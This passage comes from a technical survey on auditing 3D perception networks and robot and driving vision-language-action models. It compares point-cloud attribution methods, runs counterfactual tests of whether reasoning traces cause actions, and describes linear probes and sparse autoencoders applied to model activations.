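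Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of the points and summarised the accuracy over the whole range, so a lower figure means a better map. On PointNet, the figure was 39.2 for their feature score, 50.7 for LIME, 62.0 for plain gradients, 64.1 for critical points and 68.7 for random deletion. Gradients and critical points did badly because the order of deletion is arbitrary once the points with nonzero scores are gone. But on DGCNN, LIME did better than the feature score (34.8 compared with 41.1).

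Li and colleagues report the following results for DGCNN after deleting 500 of 1,024 points. CP++ is an earlier feature-based score by Levi and Gilboa. A "round" means recalculating the scores after some deletions.

| Method | Accuracy after deletion | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-3D, 1,000 runs | 45.2% | 4.54 s |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.7% | 0.29 s |
| LIME-3D, 100 runs | 68.0% | 0.54 s |
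| InfoCons, one pass | 73.5% | 0.01 s |
| CP++ | 75.1% | 0.01 s |
| Gradient saliency, 20 rounds | 79.9% | 0.85 s |
| Gradient saliency, one pass | 89.9% | 0.05 s |

InfoCons beats the fast methods but clearly loses to LIME-3D when LIME-3D gets its full 1,000 runs. That isn't very surprising, since LIME-3D builds its scores by dropping parts of the cloud, as the test does. An investigator can wait the five seconds LIME-3D takes, but the delay would be a problem for a robot that explained itself while moving. The gradient method, which was so effective against PointNet, comes last here. No method is best for every network, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the network under investigation.

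### Similar maps from different networks

Li and colleagues compared the gradient maps of networks with very different designs and found that they were nearly the same, with the important points clustered in the corners of the object. They attribute this to the assumption about the centre. With α = 1, the formula multiplies the gradient by r², so the map partly reflects each point's distance from the centre. A point twice as far out gets four times the score for the same gradient.

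The weak result on DGCNN counts against the explanation that networks trained on the same objects really rely on the same corners, and so does an experiment by Tan and Kotthaus. They removed the points that an explanation marked as supporting PointNet's answer and, separately, those it marked as opposing it, then checked whether the network's score moved in opposite directions. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for better explanations. For the top 15% of points, LIME-3D scored 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.48, and plain gradients −0.57. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, so the problem seems to be using a single gradient rather than using gradients at all.

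A related check, from research on images, is to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. If it hardly changes, the map cannot be describing what the network learned. Tan and Kotthaus point out that an explanation can pass this check and still be wrong, but the check would at least catch a map that mostly reflects the shape of the object.

### Clouds unlike any in training

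Li and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion test can also mislead, because removing certain points can produce a cloud unlike anything the network saw in training. Accuracy may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the network had not relied on those points. Their method came second in their own test, so they have an interest in raising this objection, but it is valid. Tan and Kotthaus likewise concede that their method produces unlikely combinations of parts.

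Comparing with random deletion does not solve this. Random deletion thins the cloud evenly, so the result resembles a sparser scan of the same object, whereas deleting the highest-scored points tends to leave holes in the cloud. A fairer baseline would cut equally large holes in random places.

Another remedy is to put something plausible in the hole. Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, divide a ModelNet40 object into 16 regions and look for a small set of regions that is enough to keep the prediction. They hold those regions fixed and replace all the others with patches from 32 training clouds, resized and moved into position. A set C is sufficient if

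Pr[ f(P̃_C) = y ] ≥ τ

where P̃_C is the cloud with the replaced regions, f is the classifier, y is the original prediction and τ is a threshold that the user picks. A logic solver proposes candidate sets, and repeated runs of the classifier decide whether each one passes.

On ModelNet40, the regions that MiSS selected preserved PointNet's prediction in 90.2% of trials, compared with 83% to 85% for four methods that produce if-then rules. For PointMLP, a newer classifier, the figures were 87.0% for MiSS and 59% to 66% for the other four methods. The experiment did not compare MiSS with LIME-3D or InfoCons. Plausible patches can still form an implausible object, such as a chair with a piece of airplane in place of its seat.

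If the search finishes, MiSS guarantees that no smaller set of regions is sufficient, assuming that a sufficient set stays sufficient when regions are added. That assumption can fail, since a network may classify a pot alone as "flower pot" but the pot and plant together as "plant". Xing and Lagniez themselves warn against treating the result as causal evidence or a safety certificate.

### From a map to a diagnosis

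Even an imperfect map can suggest what to test next. In one of Tan and Kotthaus's examples, PointNet misclassified a bathtub, and the faucet had the highest attribution. The error may have occurred because few bathtubs in the training data had faucets. They also found flower pots that PointNet had labelled "plant", with the attribution on the leaves. Either label would be reasonable, so the fault lies at least partly in the data.

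The most worrying case is the category "person", which has only 18 objects in ModelNet40's test set. PointNet recognised 11 of them. Ahmadi and colleagues found that most of the figures held something like a sword or a gun, and that the network struggled with those that stood normally with empty hands. In the figures it recognised, the SMILE map highlighted the weapon as well as the body, so the network may rely on weapons to recognise people. An auditor could test this by deleting the sword from a recognised figure and adding one to a figure that the network had missed. This would be a reason to collect better data before using such a network near people, but there are too few examples to estimate how often it would fail.

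### Detectors in traffic

A detector has to find objects in a full scene and draw a box around each, which rules out some of the methods above. Many detectors sort the points into a grid before the neural network runs, and gradients cannot pass through that step. The centre of an object also can't be treated as neutral. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) note in *OccAM's Laser* that a LiDAR can pick up the driver through a side window, and that points inside the outline may help the detector recognise a car.

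OccAM therefore treats the detector as a sealed box. For each scene it goes through the following steps:

1. Divide the space into cubes with 20-centimetre sides, turning and shifting the grid at random each time.
2. Keep or remove all the points in a cube together. At 25 metres, a cube has a 15% chance of staying. Nearby cars have more points, so the software removes more of their cubes.
3. Run the detector and compare its boxes with the original one. The similarity S combines the confidence with the match in position, size and orientation, and it is zero if the category differs or the boxes do not overlap.
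4. Repeat this 3,000 times, and give each point the average of S over the runs in which it was present.

Suppose a point on a licence plate was present in three runs with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a point on a door was present in three runs with similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging these gives the plate point a score of 0.7 and the door point a score of 0.4. A whole scene takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

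For PointPillars, a widely used detector, the maps highlighted licence plates, roof rails and window pillars on cars, and the head and shoulders of pedestrians. They also suggested causes for false alarms. The detector had mistaken a dumpster for a car, apparently because its upper rear edge resembled a roof rail. It had made the same mistake with a trailer, apparently because of its licence plate. In some scenes PointPillars reported an object in a box that contained no points. The map highlighted gaps in the ground points around the box, resembling the shadow an object casts in a laser scan.

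Schinagl and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing points only inside the detected boxes to make the random baseline fair. The detections got worse faster than with random removal. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it changed the detector instead of the scene. LiDAR also measures how strongly a surface reflects, and license plates reflect very well. When the researchers retrained PointPillars without reflectivity, the maps shifted from the plates to the edges of the car, so the maps evidently follow what the network has learned.

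Attribution maps also differ between detectors, unlike the gradient maps of classifiers. SECOND, which divides space into small cubes rather than the tall columns PointPillars uses, relied less on plates than PointPillars did and more on the thin pillars beside the windscreen. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, also found a difference using Integrated Gradients, which they computed for cars five to eight metres ahead and summed over many scenes from two driving datasets. The most critical area was the left corner of the car in PointPillars and an L-shape along the edges of the box in SECOND.

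The two studies agree fairly well on SECOND, but one describes PointPillars as a detector of plates and the other as a detector of left corners. These descriptions need not conflict, because You et al. view the car from above and sum the contributions in each grid cell. This favors cells with many points, and a laser mostly hits the near sides of a car. Still, an auditor who used only one method would have written a different report depending on which one it was.

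An auditor can test OccAM's result for the trailer by removing the plate's points, which should make the false car detection disappear. InfoCons allows a similar test for a car that PointPillars missed, where the map highlighted a short stretch of ground directly beneath the car. If PointPillars then detects the car with those points removed, the auditor has a good explanation of that one error.

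The trailer's map does not give a rule for the next scene. It does not show how many other objects with plates the detector would mistake for cars, or whether a muddy plate would have the same effect. Averages over thousands of scenes come closer to a rule, but they depend on the data. When Schinagl and colleagues examined SECOND on another driving dataset, the importance of plates and lights changed. The map also covers only the detector, not the planning software that determines whether the vehicle brakes hard for a falsely detected car or does nothing.

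### Robot arms

There is much less evidence for robot arms. No published study appears to compute attributions for a manipulation policy that works on point clouds and then test them by deletion. The closest examples are illustrations in papers that introduce new policies.

*PointMapPolicy* (2025) presents heat maps for a policy that receives 3D positions arranged like the pixels of an image. The maps cover simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and turning on a tap. Since a policy has no category score to explain, the researchers used the diffusion loss, which measures how well the network removes noise from a motion. The maps show which regions affect that error, but not why the gripper went left rather than right.

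*Adapt3R* (2025) shows attention weights on a point cloud. While the robot makes coffee, the weights are highest first on the coffee pod and later around the base of the machine, where the pod goes. This order fits the task, but later layers may not use the features that attention emphasises.

Researchers have gone further with policies that use camera images. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) traces motor commands back to image features and to the robot's own position and velocity. The policy used the images mainly at the start, to choose a path, and relied on position for fine movements and velocity for large ones. The study also found that a policy could complete its task without using the image features that matter for the task. An attribution map may therefore not highlight the relevant object, such as a cup, even when the robot succeeds.

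A proper test on a 3D policy looks feasible because DP3, the policy with the simple point encoder, works on a small point cloud. An investigator could fix the starting noise, delete the points along the edge of the shelf and measure how many centimetres the planned release point of the cup moves. The result would apply to only one action chunk. After the robot executes that chunk, the camera records a different cloud from the one in the original run, and the two runs diverge. To explain why the cup fell, the investigator would have to repeat the analysis for every chunk and work out how each motion changed what the robot measured next.

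## Whether a robot's written reasoning explains its actions

Text can give a reason for a robot's action, such as that a shelf was full, whereas an attribution map can show only that the edge of the shelf influenced the robot. Many robots now produce text before they move, so an auditor might find "the shelf is full, so the cup goes on the counter" in a log. How the text is connected to the motors determines whether the auditor should accept it as the explanation.

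### Plans, programs and reasoning traces

The oldest designs have the tightest connection between the written text and the robot's actions. In SayCan, the 2022 planner that scores a list of skills, the software runs whichever skill the chosen phrase names, and nothing else passes from the language model to the arm. In Code as Policies, another Google project from 2022, the language model writes a short program. For the cup, the program might get the shelf's height from a detector, add ten centimetres and send the gripper there. An auditor can rerun it line by line, or change the ten to twelve and see what happens. Both systems are built so that the text causes the movement, but the text doesn't show why the model picked that skill or number.

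Some VLAs write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they act, but their motion also depends on the camera images. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), Zawalski and colleagues brought the technique to VLAs as "embodied chain-of-thought reasoning" and argued that people could inspect and correct the text.

Much of the evidence comes from two families of models. DeepThinkVLA (Yin, Lin et al., 2025) controls a robot arm and has 2.9 billion weights. It writes a short paragraph before every chunk of ten movements, with sentences such as "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob." NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 drive cars. They write a single sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and an action expert then generates the car's path from the activations of the part of the model that wrote the sentence.

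The origin of DeepThinkVLA's training text is a reason for caution. The researchers started from existing recordings of robot demonstrations. A large commercial model looked at key moments in each recording and wrote suitable reasoning for them, and a smaller model filled in the frames between, for 273,465 frames in all. The text cannot have caused the demonstrated movements, since it came afterwards. A network trained on such data learns to write a plausible account and to reproduce the movement, but it can learn both without making the movement depend on the account. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a different format for traces, describes exactly this failure: the model meets its language objective and goes on predicting actions from the images. (Some VLAs pay equally little attention to their instructions.)

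### Useful traces and faithful traces

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate two properties that people easily confuse. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. They write a reasoning policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

where o is the observation, z the trace and a the action. The difficulty is the o in the first factor. Because the part that generates the action receives the observation as well as the trace, it can ignore the trace completely.

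Their strict definition of faithfulness removes that route. The trace has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃). In a faithful policy each part depends only on the one before it, and the action depends only on the manoeuvre:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Under a causal definition, written reasoning explains a car's action only if changing the reasoning changes the action, so agreement between the text and the movement is not enough. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the images originally led the model to keep its lane.

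No robot arm could satisfy the strict version, and one that did would work badly, because "Grasp the mug" does not give the handle's position to the millimetre and the arm has to keep using its cameras. A more reasonable test has two parts. If an experimenter changes the meaning of the trace and holds everything else fixed, the action should change to match the new text. If the experimenter only rewords the trace, the action should stay about the same.

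Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They took 200 samples from Alpamayo's public validation data and compared two versions of the model, one trained only to imitate examples and one trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

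Steering improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer version's reasoning. But it also improved where both versions' reasoning was equally detached from the scene, and even where the older version's reasoning was better. So reinforcement learning can improve a trajectory without improving the written reasoning. The comparison does not show whether the reasoning influenced the trajectory, because nobody altered the reasoning to see whether the trajectory changed.

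### A correct trace under a wrong instruction

Trinh and colleagues altered reasoning traces in an experiment with 600 episodes in each of four conditions. They used DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, the suite where only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks. Their software swapped object names, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

When the robot received the right instruction and wrote its own trace, it succeeded in 97.3% of episodes. When it received a wrong instruction and wrote a wrong trace from it, it succeeded in 11.5%. In the third condition, the robot received the same wrong instruction with a correct trace, which the researchers obtained by showing the model the current image and the right instruction. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. In the fourth condition, the robot received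 the right instruction with a wrong trace, and the wrong trace lowered success.

Replacing the trace changed what the robot did, so the content of the trace can affect this robot's actions and does not merely restate what the images already determined.

Before running the decisive condition, the researchers predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs, but success remained 38.0 points below them. They report this as a failed prediction and note that, had they not made the prediction, the 47.8-point recovery would have looked like proof that the trace carries nearly all the information about the goal.

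The shortfall could have several causes. The network may have followed the wrong instruction directly, or the conflict between two texts may have disrupted its behavior. Inserting the trace may also have contributed, since the software accidentally duplicated the markers around it.

The recovery also has more than one possible explanation, because the researchers removed a wrong trace and supplied a right one in the same step. They did not test a wrong instruction with an empty trace. The swap does not change the verbs, and "turn on" fits only one of the ten tasks, so a robot with no trace might have worked out some of the goals from the unchanged part of the instruction.

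### Traces the robot can do without

When the instruction is right, the same model performs almost as well without its reasoning trace. Yin and colleagues blanked out DeepThinkVLA's trace while it ran, and average success on LIBERO fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%. Replacing the trace with random text lowered success to 85.1%. The researchers conclude that the network uses a coherent trace when there is one and otherwise relies on the images.

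A version of the model trained and run without reasoning traces succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the full model after reinforcement learning. Blanking the full model's traces at run time lowered its success only to 96.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write traces, and little from the trace the robot writes on a given occasion. The traces are therefore useful without explaining much about the movements that follow them.

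Yin and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning changes this, and their main evidence is a test with altered dynamics. They limited the simulated arm's joints, so the robot needed different movements to carry out the same plan. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Normal arm | Limited joints | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
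| The same, trace blanked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA after reinforcement learning | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| The same, trace blanked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

The score of the model that had learned its reasoning by imitation dropped as much as that of a model that did not reason, so its reasoning traces gave no visible protection. After reinforcement learning, the drop shrank to 24.4 points, but it grew again when the researchers blanked the trace. They take this as a sign that the model began using its trace as a plan only after reinforcement learning.

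The paper's own table is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning made the robot rely more on its written reasoning. Blanking the trace widened the drop by 3.9 points before the training and by 3.3 points after it. If the robot had come to rely more on its text, the second figure should be clearly larger. The model became more robust, but apparently for some other reason. The reward also gives little ground for expecting greater reliance on the text, since it depended on task success and the trace's format, not on what the trace meant.

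Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested whether improving DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning would raise its success rate. They trained a second model to estimate, from the images and the words so far, whether the reasoning would be correct. When the estimate was low, their software shifted the choice of the next word towards better continuations. As judged by another AI model, the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 episodes with altered lighting, textures and clutter, the success rate did not change significantly (78.9% before, 78.3% after).

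They then checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. When the unaltered trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way during the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases and the wrong way in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved by no more than two millimetres. This lack of movement doesn't necessarily contradict the text, because a robot may first need several chunks to reach a bowl before grasping it, and a robot already holding the bowl has no reason to move its fingers. Movement in the wrong direction is harder to reconcile with the text.

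In a further test on 100 episodes, they replaced or removed the whole trace. Success was 86% with the model's own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish, and 91% both with no trace and with text that named the opposite action. None of these differences is statistically significant. The substitutions changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but in no consistent direction.

This seems to contradict the recovery that Trinh and colleagues measured in the same model, but differences in the robot's other inputs explain most of the conflict. In the Trinh experiment, the instruction was wrong and only the trace named the right object. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so a robot that ignored its trace could still tell what to do. The results still disagree on meaningless text. Gibberish did no measurable harm in the test by Karnik and colleagues, while random text lowered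 performance by 11.7 points in the test by Yin and colleagues. This may be because the two groups used different meaningless text and different episodes.

### Cars whose text matches their driving

A simpler check would be to count how often the text agrees with the movement. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *VLADriveBench* why this can mislead. They ran three driving models in CARLA, a simulator, and compared what each text implied about speed with what the car then did. ORION had the highest agreement, between 74% and 100% depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's text and driving agreed much less often in some situations, down to 13% at medium distance from a stopped car.

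The researchers then replaced ORION's text at every step on an empty road with a passage it had written before braking. This shortened the path it planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. So ORION reacts to its text, but not to what the text means. Its text and its driving agree because both are based on the same images.

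Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In continuous driving, text about a stopped car left it 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text had no effect, so the insertion itself did not cause these changes. Alpamayo R1, which lacks the later training meant to tie actions to reasoning, showed responses a third to a fifth as large.

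These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo was trained on real footage, so the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it and the text may influence its driving more. The text's effect also depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. Text describing a clear road could outweigh the image of a pedestrian near the kerb, but it made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane.

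In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the Alpamayo models on real recordings in their usual format, together with ORION and a model called AutoVLA. They rewrote the decision in each trace, measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. AutoVLA and ORION again reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to meaning, but the strongest edit moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did.

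The researchers call this a weak coupling, but they compare it with a car without cameras, which is an extreme standard. The strongest edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) is harsher about the driving VLAs it tests, calling their reasoning "ornamental". Contradictory reasons for the same scene, from emergency braking to hard acceleration, produced nearly identical paths whenever the model had its images or its recent motion as input.

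Manalu and colleagues also found that text and driving can disagree even without interference. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the car's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, slightly below the half expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that Alpamayo's text often describes small moves such as "nudge left", and a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. Still, someone who read only Alpamayo's text could not have told which way the car went.

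The researchers edited an object out of the images, and in every case they checked, the models' written reasoning stopped mentioning it. However, the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre stated in the new reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore describe the scene accurately and still not reliably predict the motion.

In both studies, the models whose text best matched their driving were the ones whose driving depended least on what the text meant. An auditor who scored the logs for agreement between text and driving would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

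Correcting the text did help Alpamayo 1.5. Karnik and colleagues used the method that had left DeepThinkVLA's success rate unchanged, and raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult clips, but the change over all 888 clips was not significant. On the difficult clips, the corrected text also contained more than twice as many statements about braking as the original, so some of the gain may come from more cautious driving rather than more accurate reasons. A control that added braking statements at random would help separate the two effects.

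### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful during training. Testing their causal definition requires altering traces again and again, which they consider impractical as a training method. They use five checks on unaltered traces instead:

1. The description fits the camera images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
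4. The planned path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The planned path fits the justification.

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. The last check rejects a path that technically carries out the stated action but does not fit its justification. For example, a path that slows the robot by only one kilometre per hour carries out "slow down", but does not fit the justification that a child is running into the road.

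They argue that a faithful policy must pass these checks, because each step gets all its information from the step before and should therefore agree with it. But an unfaithful policy could also pass. A network could work out a sensible path from the images, separately write a sensible account of the same images, and pass every check even though the account played no part in the driving. ORION comes close to this in the simulator, apart from its many factual errors.

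Even the claim that passing is necessary assumes that every step of a faithful policy makes sense, but a model can act on wrong reasoning. On one empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. The false text would have failed the first check, yet it apparently caused the car to get stuck, and an investigator would have learned the cause by reading it. The checks measure whether the reasoning is accurate and coherent as well as whether the car follows it.

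Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to apply the five checks, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. They then trained a driving model with one reward for staying close to the human driver's path and another for passing Pinocchio's checks.

On about 20,000 unseen scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this model's traces were fully consistent, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for matching experts' reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. The gains of 4% and 18% reported in the paper are these differences in percentage points. The new model's path was about 4% further from the human driver's than the path of the model rewarded only for its path. Gemini supplied the critic's labels and also graded the results, so some of the improvement may come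 from learning to match Gemini's grading.

The researchers also report that the new model responded to rare hazards 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. They used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then counted how often each model both recognised the danger and reacted because of it. The new model did so in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, or roughly five scenes compared with three. That is too few to show that consistent reasoning makes a car safer, and neither model is close to safe, since both failed this test on more than nine hazards in ten.

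*ARC* instead changes the content of the training text. Its traces link the current state to a cause, an intended effect and the next action. With these traces, the action expert attends much more to the text. Attention does not prove that the expert uses the text, so this result needs the same kind of substitution test. *Do What You Say* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and checks at run time whether a proposed action fits the written plan.

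### Inspection or rationalisation

The strongest evidence for the view that people can use reasoning traces to inspect and correct a robot comes from Zawalski and colleagues. On their hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80% when a person gave feedback on the robot's reasoning and the researchers fed a rewritten trace back into the policy. The opposing view is that a trace is a rationalisation, a plausible story about a decision the network reached by other means.

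Both can be true of one robot, because they concern different texts. The correction experiment shows what happens when a person writes something new into the trace, but not whether the robot's own sentences caused its earlier mistakes. For example, a correct trace can make DeepThinkVLA act correctly despite a wrong instruction, yet the robot normally works just as well without a trace. Being able to correct a robot in words is valuable for controlling it, but an auditor needs to know whether the robot's own reasoning caused its actions.

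Whether a reasoning trace explains a particular action seems to depend on both the model and the situation. The text has the most influence when the images and the instruction leave the decision open. When a stopped car fills the lane, the images are enough for the controller to decide to stop, so a sentence about the car is accurate but has little effect on that decision.

An investigator with access to the model can test whether a single sentence of the written reasoning affected an action. Suppose a robot wrote "the cup is above the shelf, release it" and dropped the cup four centimetres short. The investigator can restore the images and the starting noise, replace the sentence with "the cup is not yet above the shelf, keep moving", and see whether the gripper still opens. As a control, the investigator repeats the test with a paraphrase of the original sentence. If the gripper stays closed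 under the new sentence and opens under the paraphrase, the false claim about the cup's position is a good candidate for the cause.

If the gripper opens with every version of the text, the text may have had no effect, or the images may have been enough without it. The investigator would have to alter the images as well to tell which. Points in a cloud can also substitute for one another in this way.

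Traces can also have too much influence on actions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a car that follows its reasoning closely will also follow its errors. If the reasoning doesn't affect the driving, those errors do no harm, but reading it can't explain what the car does.

### Reasoning without words

Some developers are moving away from text altogether. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is the wrong medium for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "put the bowl in the drawer" stays the same over many action chunks and does little to help choose the next one. Words are also bad at expressing exact positions and forces.

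One model computes a small set of "continuous thoughts" before it acts. These are lists of numbers that the network never turns into text. It generates them one after another, so that later ones can build on earlier ones, and then uses the whole set to produce the motion. During training, a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first's, must predict the right actions from these thoughts. This is meant to keep the thoughts from becoming a code that only the first network can use.

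On a version of LIBERO with changed objects, positions, wording and tasks, the approach averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. On two real robots, its average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π0.5's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better actions alone do not show that the reasoning is good. They call the model's thoughts "shareable" and "verifiable", but only the second copy of the network shares and verifies them, and a person learns nothing from looking at the numbers that make them up.

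A robot is harder to audit when its reasoning is a list of numbers instead of text. Nobody can compare the numbers with the scene and notice that the robot is wrong about what it is holding, and an operator can't correct the reasoning with a sentence. Substitution tests also become less informative. An experimenter can swap the numbers from one run for those from another and watch the motion change, but can't write numbers that mean "the shelf is further away", or a paraphrase to use as a control.

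The loss from replacing a written trace with continuous thoughts depends on how well the trace explained the robot's actions. For a model like ORION, whose driving doesn't depend on the meaning of its words, the change would remove a misleading explanation. For Alpamayo 1.5, it would remove partial but real information about the causes. Continuous thoughts might even influence the motion more than a written trace does, since the designers left out some of the paths through which action generation could bypass them. Researchers would have to analyse these thoughts like any other activations to find out what they represent.

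## What the activations of VLAs reveal

Researchers mainly use three tools to interpret the activations they record during a VLA's rollouts. A linear probe tests whether a piece of information is present in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activations into features that a person may be able to name. Activation injection copies activations from one rollout into another to test whether they cause the robot's behaviour, so it gives the strongest causal evidence of the three.

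Much of this research uses π0.5. Its backbone is a vision-language model called PaliGemma, and its action expert has 18 layers and generates 50 time steps of motion at once.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a formula such as

ŷ = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations at one layer and ŷ estimates something the researcher already knows, such as the height of a shelf in a simulator. The researcher fits the constants w and b on some rollouts and checks the estimates on others. The formula is deliberately simple, because a more powerful probe might work out the answer for itself from raw material in the activations.

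If a robot drops a cup four centimetres short of a shelf, an investigator could train a probe to estimate the position of the shelf's edge from the network's activations. If the probe is normally accurate to within a centimetre but is also four centimetres off in the failed run, the network probably represented the shelf in the wrong place before it computed the motion.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues decoded object positions and actions from OpenVLA's activations with over 90% accuracy at most layers. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), Molinari and colleagues looked for a world model, meaning an internal representation of how the scene changes over time. They tested whether probes could recover the transition from one state to a later one, and found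 signs of such a model. This is only weak evidence that OpenVLA plans ahead, because activations that are about to produce a movement have to contain information about it, and knowing that the arm will move left is enough to predict much of how the scene will change.

A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it detects. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied six robot policies in more than 420,000 rollouts. In one experiment on π0.5, they trained classifiers to identify the robot's goal from the backbone's activations, and accuracy rose from 56.4% at layer 0 to 76.4% at layer 13. They then replaced the instruction with filler words and tried to restore the goal by editing the activations at the instruction's positions. Edits at layer 13 did not work in a pilot, but adding a single direction at layer 2 made the robot complete the chosen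 task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction and 139 of 150 with the real instruction.

The researchers could read the goal most easily at layer 13, but they could not change it there. This was probably because the action expert draws on the backbone at every layer, so it had already received the instruction from earlier layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. An SAE needs no such list, because it learns its features from the activations. It is useful because a single activation rarely has one meaning. Networks can represent more concepts than they have activations by giving each concept its own combination of them, an arrangement called superposition. An SAE learns a large dictionary of combinations and describes each token's activations with a few entries from it. Grant and colleagues use this version:

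z = TopK( W(h − b) )

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

The encoder, in the first line, takes a token's activations h and computes a score for each feature in the dictionary. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the 64 highest scores and setting the rest to zero. The decoder, in the second line, adds up the remaining features to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², with an extra term that brings unused features into use. In π0.5's action expert, each token has 1,024 activations, and the dictionary has eight times as many features.

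Suppose a token has two activations, both equal to 3, and b is zero. The dictionary has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and TopK keeps only one. The scores are 3, 3 and 4.2, so TopK keeps the third feature and the decoder outputs (2.94, 2.94). One feature with a score of 4.2 now represents both activations, and it might correspond to something in the scene.

The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. In a language model, they can read the passages in which a feature is most active or check which output words it promotes. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that neither method works well for a model that outputs motor values. Researchers instead have to compare a feature's activity with what the robot was doing at the time.

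### Memorised and general features

Swann and colleagues did this by eye for π0.5 and OpenVLA. They examined 120 randomly chosen features alongside video of the robot and judged 95 interpretable, meaning each was consistently active during some recognisable event or view. One feature in π0.5's backbone switched on at each grasp and each placement, so it switched on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and a third while the robot carried an object to its destination.

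Most interpretable features were much narrower than these. Many stayed on through one particular training episode, or through a few episodes filmed in the same scene. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised and the broader ones general. To sort thousands of them, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a classifier. For models trained on LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·ℓ)

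where o is how often the feature switches on in an episode in which it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active at all, a is its typical peak and ℓ is the share of an episode for which it stays on. The function σ converts the sum into a probability.

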